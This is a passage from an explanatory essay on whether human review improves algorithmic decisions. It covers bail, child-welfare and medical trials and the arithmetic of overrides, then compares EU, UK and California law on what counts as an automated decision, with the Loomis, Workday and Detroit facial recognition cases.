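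For CHARTwatch, Colacci and colleagues tried removing only the patients who had an alert and did not deteriorate, and concluded that this may help. An alert might have saved some of these patients, but most of them may never have been in danger. In the hospital example, this rule would remove the 40 patients whom doctors saved and also the 180 who were never in danger. The only flagged patients left in the new data would be those who deteriorated, so a model trained on those data alone would learn that the earlier model's alerts were always right. Dropping every flagged patient avoids this, but leaves the developers with hardly any recent examples of the high-risk patients for whom they built the tool.

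## Whether people and algorithms together decide better than either alone

Keeping a tool's training data usable takes work, and holding out cases can mean withholding an alert from a patient who needs it. An institution has reason to accept these burdens only if the tool improves its decisions. It could instead let the person or the tool decide alone. *Complementarity* means that the two together do better than either does alone. A tool can help a person and still fall short of this standard. If a doctor is right about 70 percent of her patients, a program about 80 percent, and the doctor with the program about 75 percent, the program has helped the doctor, but the patients would have done better still if the hospital had followed the program alone.

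### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a tool is right in 80 percent of yes-or-no cases, and its reviewer would be right in 70 percent on her own, with no connection between their mistakes. Out of 100 cases, we would expect:

| | Reviewer right alone | Reviewer wrong alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Tool wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

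When both are right or both are wrong, they give the same answer, and we can assume that she leaves it alone. The result therefore depends on the 38 cases in which they disagree. In 14 of these an override corrects the tool, and in 24 it spoils a good decision. Let r1 be the share of the 14 that she overrides and r2 the share of the 24. Her accuracy with the tool, in percent, is

56 + 14 × r1 + 24 × (1 − r2)

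She would be right 80 percent of the time if she always followed the tool, and 70 percent if she always relied on her own judgment. The most she could reach is 94 percent, because she and the tool are both wrong in six of the 100 cases.

She does better than the tool only if more than half of her overrides are correct. This requires 14 × r1 to be greater than 24 × r2, so r1 must be more than about 1.7 times r2. A reviewer who cannot tell the two kinds of disagreement apart might override half of each. With r1 and r2 both at 0.5, she is right 75 percent of the time, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the tool would do alone. A more discerning reviewer, with r1 at 0.8 and r2 at 0.3, is right 84 percent of the time. Their manager could not tell them apart by how often they follow the tool, because their adherence rates are 81 and 82 percent.

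The figure of 1.7 is the tool's odds of being right (80 to 20, or 4) divided by the reviewer's (70 to 30, or about 2.3). If the tool were right 95 percent of the time, its odds would be 19, and r1 would have to be about eight times r2. A better tool usually leads to better decisions, but it leaves the reviewer fewer chances to improve on its answers.

How much a person and a tool can gain by working together also depends on whether they make mistakes in the same cases. If the tool were right in every case where the person was right, and in ten others, she could never correct it by overriding it. This could happen if both relied on the same few facts and the tool used them better. If they were never wrong about the same case, a reviewer who always knew which one to trust would be right every time. This second situation is more likely when the person has information the tool lacks, because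 she can then be right in cases where the tool has no way to be.

### What happens in experiments

Grimon and Mills cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to improve on the better of the two when people alone outperformed the AI system, and to do worse when the system alone outperformed people.

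The arithmetic above suggests a reason. When the tool is more accurate than the reviewer, she is wrong in most of their disagreements, so she must override it selectively just to avoid making decisions worse. When she is more accurate, she can keep her own answer by default and use the tool only for occasional corrections. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that combinations also work better when people know which part of the task they do better than the tool.

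The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which included deliberately wrong suggestions, allows a similar comparison for professionals. The suggestions were right 70 percent of the time. Overall, the least experienced radiologists graded 62 percent of the mammograms correctly, so they would have done better by copying the suggestions. The most experienced graded about 71 percent correctly, nearly the same as the suggestions alone. We can't tell from these figures what either group would have scored without suggestions.

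Grimon and Mills also cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists assessed past cases. Access to an algorithm's predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading and did not account for the overlap between the two.

Overlap matters because a person can count the same evidence twice. A radiologist might start out thinking a patient is as likely to have pneumonia as not. A shadow on the X-ray raises her estimate to 60 percent, or odds of 1.5. The software has learned from such shadows and also reports 60 percent. If she treats this as new evidence, she multiplies 1.5 by 1.5 and gets odds of 2.25, or 69 percent, even though both estimates rest on the same shadow. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can overcome such mistakes, it is usually better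 to assign a case to either a person or the software than to both.

### One judge in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which the court in Dane County, Wisconsin, showed a judge the output of a risk assessment tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in some bail cases and not in others. A clerk numbered new cases in order. If the number was even, staff gave the judge a printout that scored the defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime, and included a recommendation. If the number was odd, the judge decided without the printout. In every case the judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job or family.

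The judge could require cash bail or release a defendant on a *signature bond*, a signed promise to return to court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's choices with the tool's recommendations in the first 1,891 cases.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
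| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give an adherence rate of 70 percent for this trial. By the figures in the table, that is how often the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations when the judge could not see them. Showing the recommendations raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The share of defendants given cash bail stayed at about 25 percent, because the judge moved with the tool towards cash bail in some cases and away from it in others.

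It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because of a problem called selective labels. Nobody can observe how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so the judge's error rate is unknown both with and without the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that researchers can still calculate the difference between those two rates. They count a decision as an error if a defendant given a signature bond misbehaves, or if a defendant given cash bail would have behaved well on a signature bond.

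Because the court assigned the printouts at random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. The judge gives some of these people a signature bond, and we see that they behave well. The judge gives the rest needless cash bail, so we can't see how they would have behaved on a signature bond. If the tool lowers the first group's share by one percentage point, it must raise the second's by one point.

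We can try this with the counts Imai and colleagues published for missed court dates. Without the tool's output, 23.1 percent of defendants received a signature bond and missed court, and 51.6 percent received one and appeared. With it, the figures were 23.3 and 51.1 percent. The first kind of error rose by 0.2 points and the second by about 0.6, for a total increase of 0.8 points. By the same calculation, total error fell by 1.7 points for new crimes and rose by 2.0 points for violent ones.

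None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, and Ben-Michael and colleagues also find no significant improvement. Simple 95 percent intervals around these three figures would extend about seven points either way for missed court dates and new crimes, and about five for violent crimes. The trial gives no evidence of a benefit, but it does not rule out one large enough to matter to a court.

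The tool alone would have done worse than the judge. It decided no cases in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results compatible with the data. Following every recommendation would have produced significantly more errors for missed court dates and violent crimes than the judge made with or without the tool. Most of the difference was needless cash bail, which the tool recommended for more than a third of defendants. A large language model making the decisions also did worse than the judge.

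This result partly reflects where people set the cut-off. A formula that reflects local tolerance for risk turns the scores into a recommendation, and a more lenient formula would have recommended less cash bail from the same scores. The comparison also depends on how we weigh the errors. If needless bail is as bad as a violent crime, a judge should require bail only when violence is more likely than not, which is rare when about 6 percent of defendants are arrested for it. If the crime is 20 times as bad, the cut-off drops to about a 5 percent chance of violence, and a harsh tool looks much better. Imai and colleagues similarly conclude that the recommendations may be too severe unless new crimes are weighted heavily enough.

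Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge. That judge was already more accurate than the tool and had little to gain from it, but the tool might help a judge who is less careful or harsher.

### Harsher judges in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from a second trial of the same assessment, in four Utah counties. The judges decided from written files, without a hearing. Their starting position was nearly the opposite of that in the first trial. When they could not see the tool's recommendation, they were harsher than the tool in 52.7 percent of all cases, imposing cash bail where it would have recommended release without bail. When they could see it, this fell to 46.1 percent, and the share of defendants released without bail rose from about 18 to 24 percent.

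So the tool made these judges more lenient, while in Wisconsin it left the overall use of cash bail unchanged. Whether leniency was an improvement depends on the burden cash bail places on the defendant and on what it prevents. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types. Whether or not the judge imposes cash bail, a *safe* defendant would not be rearrested and a *hopeless* one would be. A *preventable* defendant would be rearrested only without cash bail, and a *backlash* defendant only with it.

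Suppose two groups of defendants each have a 40 percent chance of rearrest if released without bail. Bail would prevent most of those rearrests in one group and none in the other. Both groups get the same risk score, but the judge has a reason to require bail only in the first. Each defendant gets only one decision, so nobody can observe which group he belongs to. The researchers estimate average results by assuming that nothing outside the file influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. That assumption is more plausible than usual because they had the same files as the judges.

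The analysis then varies the assumed harms instead of choosing one set. The more harm it attributes to cash bail itself, the wider the range of other assumptions under which decisions made with the tool are better than those made without it. Under some assumptions, neither is clearly better. A court therefore cannot determine from the trial whether to adopt the tool until it has decided how much needless bail matters.

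### Injuries among children in Colorado

The best field evidence that people and algorithms together decide better than either alone comes from Grimon and Mills's trial, which covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Across the whole sample, children whose screening teams had access to the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries (0.13 per child instead of 0.17). That estimate is compatible with effects ranging from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent (p = 0.068). The study's abstract gives the fall as 29 percent.

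Grimon and Mills's main measure combines six kinds of hospital visit, including those for injuries, avoidable emergencies and exposure to drugs. It fell by 0.05 standard deviations with the tool (p = 0.046). The change was larger among the children who fared worst. Without the tool, 1.5 percent of children were in the most harmed 1 percent of the sample, compared with about 0.6 percent with it. Grimon and Mills had not registered that comparison in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

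Since the teams investigated high-scoring families no more often than before, they seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Children whom they screened out later came to less harm when the team had access to the score, by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations, though the interval just includes zero. Nobody investigated those children in either group, and the two groups were alike to begin with, so teams with the tool were probably better at recognising who was safe.

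Almost all the benefit came in difficult cases. About half the children had notes containing a question mark or a word such as "unclear". For them, access to the score reduced the harm measure by about 0.10 standard deviations, and for the others it made no difference. The benefit was similarly concentrated in cases that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. This fits the explanation that the score saved workers from piecing together a long history, although a case can be difficult for many reasons.

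Complementarity also requires that the teams did better than the tool alone. Grimon and Mills could not test this directly, so they asked what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. When the workers and this rule agreed, the result was already known. When only the workers chose to investigate a child, the researchers assumed that not investigating would have done no harm, which favours the tool. When only the rule would have investigated, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how much the investigation would have helped the child.

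Even with that favourable assumption, the rule did somewhat worse than workers with the tool unless a visit did an implausible amount of good. The difference was not statistically significant. We can be fairly confident that the tool helped the teams. We can be less confident that the teams improved on the tool, which is only the more likely interpretation of a model's results.

Requiring teams to investigate every child with the top score of 20 would probably have prevented little further harm. Among children with that score whom teams screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the tool, but only 0.1 above when they had it. With the tool, teams had apparently found most of the high-scoring children who needed investigating. Following the scores alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children, without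 any detectable further reduction in harm.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found weaker effects in another large rollout. Because of a technical fault, the software in a western American county could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 to measure how the gap between morning and afternoon decisions changed once the tool arrived. With scores available, teams investigated fewer low-risk families and assigned more of the remaining cases to a less intrusive track. They treated higher-risk families much as before, and the effects faded over time.

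These are changes in decisions, so they don't show whether children were safer. But the fading is a reason to be cautious about short trials. In Colorado the benefit was about the same for children referred in the first three quarters of the 17-month trial, and those referred in the last quarter weren't followed for long enough to observe hospital visits. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool, so she deserves credit for reporting modest effects.

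### Giving the reviewer something to add

Because the Colorado tool did not use the new allegation, the workers were less likely to make the same mistakes as the tool. Grimon and Mills think this division of information may have been essential, and suggest that designers could deliberately leave some information out of a tool for the reviewer to consider.

Leaving the allegation out of the tool is sensible if the tool loses little accuracy. If the allegation would have improved the tool a lot, leaving it out helps the reviewer beat the tool by making the tool less accurate. Complementarity is worth having only as a way to improve the agency's final decisions.

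Letting a reviewer adjust a result can make it worse when the reviewer has nothing to add. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova on Oxford Law Blogs, describes an experiment with 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich. The students used short profiles to predict how other people had done in a maths test. They could take an estimate from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers had matched the two estimates to be almost identical.

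When students had to accept the model's estimate unchanged, 66 percent chose to use the model. When they could adjust the estimate, that share rose by seven percentage points, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and they tended to make smaller adjustments when they did correct a large error.

Greater use of the model brought no benefit here, because the human estimates were just as good. It could help in an office where staff would otherwise ignore a model that outperforms them. The students were also not professionals and knew only what they had read about the people in the profiles, so the result is more relevant to a bail judge with a two-page summary than to a social worker who remembers the family.

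### Choosing when to show the output

Instead of relying on the reviewer to notice when a tool is wrong, an institution can use the tool's own uncertainty to divide the work. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways of doing this. *Selective abstention* hides uncertain predictions, so that the reviewer decides those cases alone. *Selective friction* shows them with a warning, such as a yellow flag. Both use a measure called *entropy*,

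H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it considers both outcomes equally likely. If the institution sets the limit at 0.9, it will hide or flag predictions between about 32 and 68 percent.

Suppose the tool that is right in 80 of 100 cases is certain about 70 of the 100 and gets 63 of those right. It is uncertain about the other 30 and gets 17 right. If the reviewer accepts its answers in the first group, decides the other 30 cases herself and gets 21 right, they reach 84 percent together. That matches the discerning reviewer, although this reviewer never had to spot the tool's mistakes. But cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. If she gets only 16 of the 30 right, they reach 79 percent, and the hospital or court would do better to show her every case.

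Sargeant and colleagues doubt that unaided judgment deserves so much trust, particularly when the outcome lies in the future and the reviewer can't predict it better than the model. They also warn that models' predictions are often less certain for groups with little data. A bank that hides uncertain predictions might send many more applicants from such a group to a slower and less consistent manual process. Their analysis is legal and conceptual, and they say nobody can assume the yellow flag improves decisions.

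A flag could at least help a reviewer decide how to divide her time. If she has eight hours for 40 cases and the tool flags 12, she could spend about 28 minutes on each flagged case and five on each of the others. The Colorado trial offers some support for this among professionals, since the benefits there came in cases that teams found uncertain. But the workers in that trial identified the difficult cases themselves, and teams with the score did not spend noticeably longer on discussion.

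### Changing how the reviewer works

Asking a reviewer for her own judgment first should raise r1, but it may also raise r2 by making her stick to wrong answers. In both Colorado studies, professionals heard or discussed the allegation before opening the score, but neither study compared this order with the reverse, so we don't know how much the order contributed to the results.

Sargeant and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations, a popular remedy, made people more willing to accept a model's answer whether or not it was correct. If an explanation halves both r1 and r2, the reviewer who overrode half of everything improves from 75 to 77.5 percent accuracy, while the discerning one falls from 84 to 82. Both move closer to the tool's own accuracy. The Colorado workers knew which facts the model used but received no explanation of individual scores, and the tool still seems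 to have helped them.

An agency could also plant errors by occasionally showing the reviewer a wrong recommendation in a case whose answer it already knows. This would help it estimate r1 and r2, which it cannot do from an ordinary log. Suppose it plants errors in 100 cases, 70 of which the reviewer would get right alone, and she corrects the error in 60 of those 70. Her r1 is then about 0.86. To estimate r2, the agency would also need to show her correct recommendations in similar cases, since a reviewer can catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

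Planting errors to test reviewers is safer in old files than in live ones, where a missed error could hurt somebody. The mammography experiment tested professionals with planted errors, and a computer fault exposed hotline workers in Allegheny County to errors in much the same way. These cases help us measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, but they don't show whether regular tests would keep reviewers alert or just teach them to distrust the tool.

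Discussion in a group may help because colleagues make different mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 78 percent of the time. Suppose they use a tool that is right 80 percent of the time and whose errors are independent of theirs. A single reviewer who disagrees with the tool must override it more than about 1.7 times as often when right as when wrong to do better than the tool alone. For the majority, the ratio falls to about 1.1. Real teams gain less, since their members read the same file and listen to the same supervisor.

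In the Colorado trial, the tool's benefits to children appeared larger in bigger teams, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the county had not assigned team sizes at random. Every team in the trial discussed its cases, so the trial cannot show whether a social worker deciding alone would have used the score equally well.

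## Who counts as having decided, in law and in practice

When a bank turns down a loan applicant, her legal rights can depend on whether a person or a program refused her. European, British and Californian law all give people extra protection when software decides their cases without real human involvement, but their tests for that involvement differ in whose conduct matters and what would prove it.

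### When producing a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects for the person or affects her similarly significantly. Automated processing includes *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or she explicitly consents.

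A credit agency seems to escape this rule, since it only calculates a score and the bank makes the decision. The German agency SCHUFA made this argument when a woman known as OQ complained about the agency. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

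The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case in December 2023, holding that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023). The calculation was plainly automated profiling, and it significantly affected the applicant because the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The agency that produces a score has therefore already made an automated decision when that score plays "a determining role" in granting credit.

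The judges were also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score from the agency. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. This is a good reason to give her rights against the agency, though it has more to do with who can explain the score than with who exercised judgment.

The judgment leaves open whether the bank's refusal is also an automated decision, and how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the score to count as one. Refusing low-scoring applicants in "almost all cases" is enough, but refusing 70 percent of them may not be. The argument about a gap depends on there being three parties, so it applies less clearly to a bank that calculates its own scores.

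The Austrian data protection authority applied the judgment in September 2025. A man had applied online to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, which rejected him automatically because of a score from the credit agency KSV1870. According to noyb (2025), the privacy group that represented him, the authority found the scoring unlawful, reprimanded both companies for their lack of transparency, and ordered them to explain their decisions. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the authority also banned KSV1870 from calculating and passing on scores about him for use in an automated decision without his consent. The ban applies only to him, and the decision was not final when noyb reported it.

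KSV1870 maintained that its probabilities don't significantly influence its customers' decisions, according to heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent*. Its contracts also require customers to follow data protection law and to compensate KSV1870 if they don't. noyb's original complaint, *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870*, objected that the agency and its customers seemed to pass responsibility for reviewing individual cases back and forth. Heise online reports that the man's score was wrong and the agency later improved it. A review by either company might have saved him the search for another supplier.

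In February 2025 the CJEU also ruled that a person must receive an explanation that lets her understand and challenge an automated decision. In that case, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment (IDPC, 2025). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax Article 22 so that an organisation could rely on a contract as its reason for automating a decision even if a person could have made it.

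### Meaningful involvement in British law

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. As in the EU, the rules cover only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect.

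The consequences are milder than in the EU. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. Under Article 22C, an organisation must tell people about automated decisions, let them comment, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result. Article 22B keeps stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Article 22D lets a minister define, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

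Until a minister does so, the most detailed account comes from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to know how the system works, what its results mean and where it can go wrong; and
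- consider the information on which the decision rests.

The reviewer should check every person's case, because checking only a sample leaves everyone else without human involvement. Building the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

The ICO gives an example of human involvement that does count. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager relies entirely on what the system recorded, but he makes the decision himself.

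On the same day, the ICO reported on its work with more than 30 employers that use automated tools in recruitment. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports, as a main finding, that employers often rely solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. These employers may not be typical, but the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean*, an employer that relies solely on the tools has two lawful options: admit that the process is automated and add the safeguards, or make the review meaningful.

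### California's three conditions

California's rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the definition. For human involvement, the reviewer must

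1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the reviewer fails any of these, and the decision is a significant one, such as one about lending, housing or employment, the business must give notice before using the technology. It must also explain the technology's logic to people who ask and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception is for businesses that offer a human appeal.

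An earlier, much broader draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, which could have included a score that a careful officer merely relied on. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency narrowed the definition to focus on a riskier use of the technology and to make the rules simpler for businesses to follow.

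Critics told the California Privacy Protection Agency that companies would now add a token reviewer to escape the rules, as they said businesses had done under New York City's law on hiring algorithms. Some wanted the text to require that reviewers have enough time and resources as well as authority. The agency declined, replying in *FSOR Appendix B* that analysing an output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". It also told businesses that a reviewer need not examine *all* the information. Businesses can still argue about how much a reviewer must read, but they can hardly argue that a reviewer may read nothing.

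### Sixty refusals an hour

Suppose a bank buys a score for each loan applicant from a credit agency. Its software proposes a refusal whenever the score is below a cut-off, and a loan officer must approve each refusal before the applicant hears about it. She has taken a course on the scores and has the power to change any result. She approves 60 refusals an hour without opening any files. She spends a minute on each, 50 times as long as Cigna's doctors spent on the average claim, but she sees only a name, a score and a button.

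In the EU, if the bank refused 985 of last year's 1,000 low-scoring applicants, the agency's score very probably played a determining role, which would mean the agency made an automated decision about each of them. The officer's habits matter to this question only because they help explain the 985 refusals. The bank may have made an automated decision too. European data protection authorities warned in 2018 guidance that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding token human involvement, and that a reviewer should consider all the relevant data.

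In Britain, the answer depends on what the officer did in each case. She has authority and some training, but she does not assess the decisions or consider the applicants' data. By the ICO's criteria, the refusals are solely automated, and the bank is responsible for them. It may keep refusing people this way if it provides the four safeguards.

Under California's test, she meets the third condition and perhaps the first, but not the second. But her bank would probably still have no duties under these rules. Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-Making Technology Regulations* notes that they don't apply to lending decisions based on data already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That law covers much of a bank's information about its applicants. California's test would matter more if she approved refusals of rental applications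 for a large property company.

All three tests treat her original way of working as automated. They come apart when she changes it.

| What the officer does | EU: did the agency decide by producing the score? | UK: is the refusal solely automated? | California's definition: is there human involvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens no files | Very probably | Yes | No |
| Studies one file in ten, still refuses almost everyone | Very probably | Yes, for the other nine | Not for the other nine |
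| Studies every file, still refuses almost everyone | Perhaps | Probably not | Yes |
| Studies every file, lends to a third of them | Less likely | No | Yes |

The third row is the hardest. If she studies the files and then defers to the score, the bank is drawing strongly on it, and in the EU the applicant may have rights against the agency. In Britain and California, her study of the files would probably make the decision human, although a British court would have to consider how much it relied on profiling. But she may instead have refused these applicants because their files showed large debts, and would have refused them even without seeing a score.

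Telling these apart under the EU's test requires evidence of the score's influence. "Draws strongly" suggests that the score changed what the bank did, whereas "in almost all cases" describes how often low scores and refusals went together. The two can differ, as with any adherence rate. If officers who saw only the files would have refused 900 of the 1,000 low-scoring applicants, the score added a net 85 refusals. A regulator could find this out by having the bank hide scores from its officers in a random sample of applications. An applicant couldn't, and the agency might not know either, since it doesn't see what each customer does with its scores.

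The British and Californian tests require evidence of how the officer does her work. Computer logs would show whether she opened a file and for how long, and her manager could produce training records and targets. We would also want to know what happened to officers who changed results. This evidence is easier to collect but also easier to fake. An officer can open 60 files an hour without reading any of them, and a bank that knows regulators count clicks may have its officers click more.

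Whether a decision counts as automated depends heavily on the wording of the law. Britain's 2025 Act has a separate test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. By that standard, none of our loan officer's decisions would count as automated, because she has an opportunity to intervene in each one, even at 60 an hour.

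If reading a file takes eight minutes, a real review of 60 refusals would take the officer eight hours rather than one. A British bank could instead admit that its refusals are automated and review only those that applicants contest. If three of the 60 applicants contest theirs, the officer can spend 20 minutes on each case in the same hour. Those three would be better off than if the bank pretended that she reviewed every refusal. The other 57 would lose nothing, because she wasn't reading their files anyway, though some may have had good grounds to complain and not known it.

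### Duties on designers, judges and vendors

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act applies earlier, when a company designs a high-risk system, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. The company must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. A bank could easily give our loan officer a warning about automation bias and a button for overriding the software, but it may matter more to applicants whether "support" includes eight minutes per file.

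The best-known ruling on risk scores in American criminal courts is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had received six years in prison after a judge considered his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment. He argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose formula the company kept secret. The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required that judges receive written warnings about the tool's weaknesses and give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score.

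The Wisconsin court and the CJEU addressed nearly the same problem, a score that determines the outcome, but they made different people responsible for it. In Wisconsin the judge must ensure that the score does not determine the sentence, and the main evidence that it did not is the judge's own account. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may well have been right, but he had seen the score, and people are bad at knowing what they would have done otherwise. A judge can also always find other reasons for a sentence in a criminal file.

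In *Mobley v. Workday*, the defendant is the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and that every employer rejected him. He claims that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday replies, much as SCHUFA did, that its customers decide whom to hire. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling settled whether the tools discriminate. If Mobley wins, a vendor could be liable for a rejection even though an employer made the final decision.

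### The moral crumple zone

Institutions assign blame as well as legal responsibility. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described one way this goes wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, had to take over.

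Whether our loan officer would be in a moral crumple zone depends on who chose the pace, which the log might not show. She would be in one if the bank required 60 refusals an hour and then disciplined her for missing an obvious error, because she would take the blame for a review she had no time to perform. But if the bank allows eight minutes per file and she prefers to finish early, she deserves much of the blame.

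It is harder to say who decided in the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongfully arrested in January 2020. A man had stolen watches from a shop in October 2018, and a facial recognition search found a resemblance between a poor security camera image of him and an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The search report stated in capital letters that the result was an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest. Officers were supposed to verify it. A detective put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. Police arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. His lawyer said that nobody had asked beforehand whether he had an alibi.

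The line-up looked like a second opinion, but it mostly repeated the search. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then compared his photograph with the same video. Detroit's police chief said later that year that the software, if used alone, would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time. This was a rough remark and not a measurement, but suppose it is right, so that a match has a 4 percent chance of being the thief. Suppose also that the contractor would pick the real thief 90 percent of the time and an innocent lookalike 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds after she picks someone are

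(0.04 / 0.96) × (0.9 / 0.8) ≈ 0.047

or a probability of about 4.5 percent. Her choice has added half a percentage point. A check that didn't depend on the man's face could have added much more. If police had looked for his phone's location, and would have found it near the shop for 90 percent of guilty men and 2 percent of innocent ones, a positive result would have raised the probability to about 65 percent. A negative one would have cleared him almost completely.

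Elish's idea fits this case only in part. More than a year passed between the theft and the arrest, so the detective, unlike a pilot with seconds to react, had time to look for other evidence. He also had a written warning. He deserves some of the blame. But the police department had bought a tool that its own chief estimated was nearly always wrong when used alone, and the department had let a line-up of lookalikes count as verification. Others who could have stopped the arrest, including the magistrate who approved the warrant, relied on what the detective told them.

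In 2023, Detroit police wrongly arrested another person, Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. A later chief blamed poor investigative work rather than the technology. That explanation is close to what Elish describes, even if it was partly true. An explanation can be accurate about the officer and still draw attention away from the people who decided how officers should use the tool.

The 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit placed more responsibility on the institution. The city paid him $300,000. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They must also train officers in the technology's risks and audit earlier cases in which they used it to obtain a warrant. An officer still makes the final decision under these rules, but looking at a match no longer counts as checking it.

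### Whether oversight makes bad tools acceptable

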